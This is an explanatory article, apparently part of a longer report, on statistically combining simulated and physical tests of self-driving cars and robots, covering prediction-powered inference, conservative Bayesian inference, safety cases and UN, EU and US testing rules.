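Testers can combine two layers statistically if both produce the same kind of result for the same scenarios. Suppose the example car fails in 2% of 10,000 random simulated runs. Testers then draw another 200 scenarios at random and run each one both in simulation and physically.

| | Passes physically | Fails physically |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 191 | 4 |
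| Fails in simulation | 1 | 4 |

The physical car fails in 8 of the 200 scenarios, or 4%. With so few runs, the 95% margin of error is ±2.7 percentage points. The large simulation gives 2% with a margin of only ±0.3 points, but this is the failure rate of the simulated car, and the testers want the rate for the physical one.

The matched pairs show how far the simulation is off. The car failed three more times physically than in simulation, which is 1.5% of 200, so the testers add 1.5 points to the simulated rate:

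*corrected rate* = 2% + (8 − 5) / 200 = 3.5%

The margin of error is ±2.2 points and comes mainly from variation in the differences between paired results. A pair has a difference of 1 if the car fails only in the physical test, −1 if it fails only in simulation, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The variance of these differences is 5/200 − 0.015² = 0.0248, compared with 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384 for the physical results alone. Dividing 0.0248 by 200, adding the variance of the large simulation (0.000002) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.12 points, which is multiplied by 1.96 to get the margin.

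The testers would have needed about 305 physical runs to reach the same margin without simulation. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would only reduce the margin from 2.20 to 2.18 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, because it uses a small number of true results to correct a large number of cheap predictions. It is closely related to an older technique, control variates, which uses a quantity with a well-known average to reduce the error in another. In the matched scenarios, the simulated failure rate was 2.5%, slightly above the 2% in the large simulation. These scenarios were therefore probably a little harder than average, and the physical rate of 4% is probably a little too high. The control-variates formula corrects for this:

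*corrected rate* = 4% − β × (2.5% − 2%)

The weight β determines how much the simulation counts. A weight of 1 gives the 3.5% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best weight is the covariance of the physical and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated results, multiplied by *k*/(*k* + *n*), where *n* is the number of pairs and *k* is the number of additional simulations. Here that weight is 0.76, which gives 3.6% ± 2.1 points.

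The choice of weight matters more when the simulator is poor. If the eight physical and five simulated failures had occurred in 13 different scenarios, a weight of 1 would have given a margin of ±3.5 points, which is wider than with no simulation, and the best weight would have been close to zero.

More than half of the estimated physical failures come from cases that passed in simulation, as in the earlier example of matched tests. These cases contribute about 2.0 of the 3.6 percentage points (98% × 4/195).

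### When the correction is valid

Testers have to draw the matched scenarios at random from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that distribution has to reflect real traffic. If they instead chose 100 simulated failures and 100 simulated passes, about 82 of the 200 would fail in physical tests. The plain average of 41% would not estimate the physical failure rate in traffic unless they weighted the simulated failures by 2% and the simulated passes by 98%. Both runs in a pair must also use the same software version and pass criterion.

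The margin of ±2.7 points for the physical runs comes from an approximation that is rough when there are only eight failures. An exact calculation gives a range of 1.7% to 7.7% instead of 1.3% to 6.7%. The approximation is most misleading when no failures or disagreements occur. If all 200 pairs had agreed, the formula would have given 2% ± 0.3 points, as if the simulator were perfect. By the formula for clean random runs, the verdicts could still differ in up to about 1.5% of scenarios. This is a serious limitation for safety, because the failures that matter most are usually too rare to appear in a few hundred pairs.

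A corrected average also does not show where the failures occur. A failure rate of 3.5% could mean the car fails occasionally in all conditions, or that it fails in nearly every encounter at dusk on a wet road. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only average performance, and they describe measuring rare, extreme outcomes and testing known weaknesses as separate tasks.

### Results in robotics and driving

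In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to robot arms. They drew a large set of real situations at random, built a simulated copy of each and ran the robot physically in a random subset. Their margins of error are valid for any number of trials, so they don't need the rough approximation above.

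With two learned controllers, the method needed 20–25% fewer physical trials to reach a similar margin. This gain is modest but useful, because researchers in this field often report only 20 to 40 trials. The study also includes a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To guard against this, one version of the method also calculates a range from the physical trials alone.

Luo and colleagues, mainly at NVIDIA, reported a much larger gain for driving. They reconstructed 138 recordings of a car at intersections in a simulator. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle in each recording and its simulated copy, then added 781 simulated runs. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995. Combined with the added runs, the 138 pairs gave an estimate of the average distance as precise as 807 real recordings would have given.

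This is an unusually favourable case because the simulator rebuilt the same drives and the same driving software controlled the car in both, so the distances were likely to be similar. The average closest distance was also about 10 m, and knowing this average precisely reveals little about how often the car comes within half a metre of another vehicle.

The gain was far smaller for a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. Real and simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding the simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. A learned formula that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6%, partly because the team could not reuse the 40 or 50 pairs used to train the formula. Luo and colleagues equate that reduction with running 38% more real tests, but based on their published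 variances, about 6% more would have achieved it.

The method can also connect two layers of simulation. Luo and colleagues used open-loop results, which take little compute, to improve estimates of closed-loop performance on nuPlan, a public collection of driving scenarios. For scenes with long vehicles nearby, 350 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop runs plus 1,669 further open-loop runs gave the same precision as 715 closed-loop runs.

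*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* uses control variates to find failures instead of estimating an average. Before each expensive test, it predicts the result for a candidate scenario by combining the results of earlier expensive tests with a cheaper stand-in's results on nearby scenarios.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Matched runs leave out much of what engineers know. For example, engineers may have tested the detector thoroughly or proved a property of the controller, but neither result is a pass or failure in a matched scenario. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the physical trial. However, engineers can rarely justify a complete prior.

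Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose engineers are 80% confident, before the trial, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 100,000. They want to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000. The worst case that fits their belief is an 80% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. A car of the second kind breaks the requirement but has the best possible chance of passing the trial anyway. After *N* random physical runs without a failure, the engineers' confidence in the requirement is at least:

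0.8 × 0.99999ᴺ / (0.8 × 0.99999ᴺ + 0.2 × 0.999ᴺ)

For 1,000 runs, this is 91.5%. If the engineers had assumed that an unsafe car would fail in 1% of scenarios, the same 1,000 runs would have given them 99.999% confidence, because such a car would almost certainly have failed at least once. The conservative method prevents them from gaining confidence through such a convenient assumption.

The result still depends heavily on the initial confidence.

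| Confidence before the trial that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 4,370 |
| 50% | About 2,970 |
| 80% | About 1,570 |
| 90% | About 750 |

Simulated runs cannot count directly towards *N*, because they are evidence about the simulated car. They can support the initial confidence, but somebody has to judge by how much. If the car fails during the trial, the engineers also have to state a lowest plausible failure rate. Without one, the worst case would put all of their 80% initial confidence on a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out.

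Bloomfield and colleagues propose this method for combining evidence from development with evidence from trials, and cite two applications to automated vehicles. One uses records of human drivers taking over from the automation. The other builds initial confidence from work at each stage of development, such as proofs about the network, then updates it with data from successful operation.

### A safety argument in layers

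Bloomfield and colleagues make the calculation part of a structured safety argument, in which evidence supports detailed claims, which in turn support a claim about the whole system. For a learned sensor, the main claim is that it recognises objects as required. One branch of the argument covers development, including the algorithm, data, training process and tools, and the other covers real and simulated trials. A separate claim has to justify how engineers combine confidence from the two branches, and Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging".

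The evidence falls into generic, development, simulated and real layers. A test of the YOLO network on a public image collection, for instance, is generic evidence. It can show that the network is fast enough, but it is unlikely to support a claim about detection in a particular city. A test on images of traffic lights is more relevant. If the network finds 87% of the lights, the result can support a claim about detecting them, provided that the images are representative of the place where the car will drive.

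Even evidence from real roads may not measure what the claim is about. In one example, human drivers took control from the automated car 110 times in 1.4 million miles. This supports only the claim that the car will have at most 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about two for conventional cars in the United States. Most takeovers do not prevent a crash, so they are a very indirect measure of crashes, and the figure does not show that the automated car is more dangerous.

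The argument also includes reasons for doubt, such as faulty test equipment, unrealistic simulations or missing edge cases. Engineers have to answer each doubt or lower their confidence. A reviewer can then see gaps that a single failure rate would not show, but still has to judge how much each remaining doubt matters.

### The UN rules

Regulators have adopted a similar approach. The UN rules of June 2026 centre on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

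Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, besides simulations, track tests and road trials, manufacturers need a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and independent external audits. They must show that both their simulators and their physical tests are credible. Once the vehicles are in service, manufacturers must keep monitoring them and report critical and significant occurrences. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls this reporting a feedback loop, but the reports go to regulators and do not by themselves add tests to the manufacturer's simulator.

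The rules contain few fixed limits. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This makes sense for vehicles that operate in very different conditions, but it leaves much of the judgement to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

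The rules consist of two legal texts, and neither was fully in effect by early December 2026. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives these countries six months to object, after which the regulation will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them have done so. The other is a Global Technical Regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States. Each country still has to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

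### EU rules on simulator credibility

EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles has set detailed rules on simulators since 2022. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but approval may not rest on it alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's operating conditions. In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h. The manufacturer must also convince the authority that the vehicle remains safe in untested conditions.

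The regulation assesses a simulator by its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Many of the detailed duties address errors of the kind that could affect tests of the example car:

| What the manufacturer must do | Example of an error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Estimate numerical errors, including those from time steps and rounding | A 0.1 s physics step shortens the braking distance by 75 cm |
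| Measure the variation in random models and be able to repeat a run exactly | The same scenario passes once and fails the next time |
| Vary the inputs to find those with the greatest effect | A small error in the road's grip changes the verdict |
| Justify the accepted difference between simulated and real results | The simulated car stops with half a metre to spare, but the real one hits the pedestrian |
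| Keep each simulator version used for approval and trace results to it | Engineers compare results from two different versions |

The manufacturer also has to document the data behind the simulator and show that the people who validate and use it are competent. The outcome is a defined range of uses for which the simulator is credible, so it may be acceptable for testing braking logic but not for testing a camera at dusk.

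These requirements are thorough, but the regulation leaves each manufacturer to propose and justify an acceptable difference between simulation and reality, so two manufacturers could justify different tolerances for similar cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly by adding requirements for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h, but it did not change the part on simulator credibility.

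### US defence guidance

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams but sets no approval limits. It warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because they have so many possible inputs and small changes in input can alter their outputs. Frequent changes to the system add to the problem. As a result, test teams can't easily generalise from particular tests to the whole system.

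The guidebook recommends treating testing as a continuous activity from the earliest design stage, rather than as separate events. It also recommends that test teams help write testable requirements and use mathematical proofs and simulation to complement physical tests. This agrees well with the layered procedure. However, the February 2025 edition is the first release, and it leaves more detailed guidance on validating and accrediting models and data to later editions.

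### No common scale for the evidence

None of these rules contains a formula for combining a detection rate, a simulated collision rate, a few dozen track runs and an audit. A fair objection is that no accepted formula exists, so assessors may interpret "the evidence as a whole" however they want.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that performance measures for learned components are "hard to compare and combine", and the only remedy they list is further research. Their report dates from 2021, but the problem remains. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies of the reality gap reported more than one of the main kinds of measure, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences between simulation and reality cause a wrong test verdict. Regulators have not settled the matter either. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on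 replacing some physical tests with virtual ones left open how to define levels of credibility and set safety margins.

The statistical methods address only part of the objection. Matched runs work when both layers give comparable results for the same scenarios, but they cannot convert an audit into a failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference can include the audit, but only after someone expresses its value as a probability. If one expert chooses 50% and another 90%, the first will require four times as many clean runs as the second, and the method provides no way to establish which is right.

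A developer can avoid some of the weighing by giving every layer a veto, so that a good result at one layer cannot compensate for a failure at another. If the detector misses one pedestrian in ten at dusk, a million successful simulated runs in daylight do not change the decision. This is probably the most defensible rule at present, because it does not require putting the results on a common scale. However, a faulty test can block a safe car, and passing every layer still does not give the car an overall failure rate. Somebody must also decide how strict each layer's conditions should be, which brings back some of the weighing.
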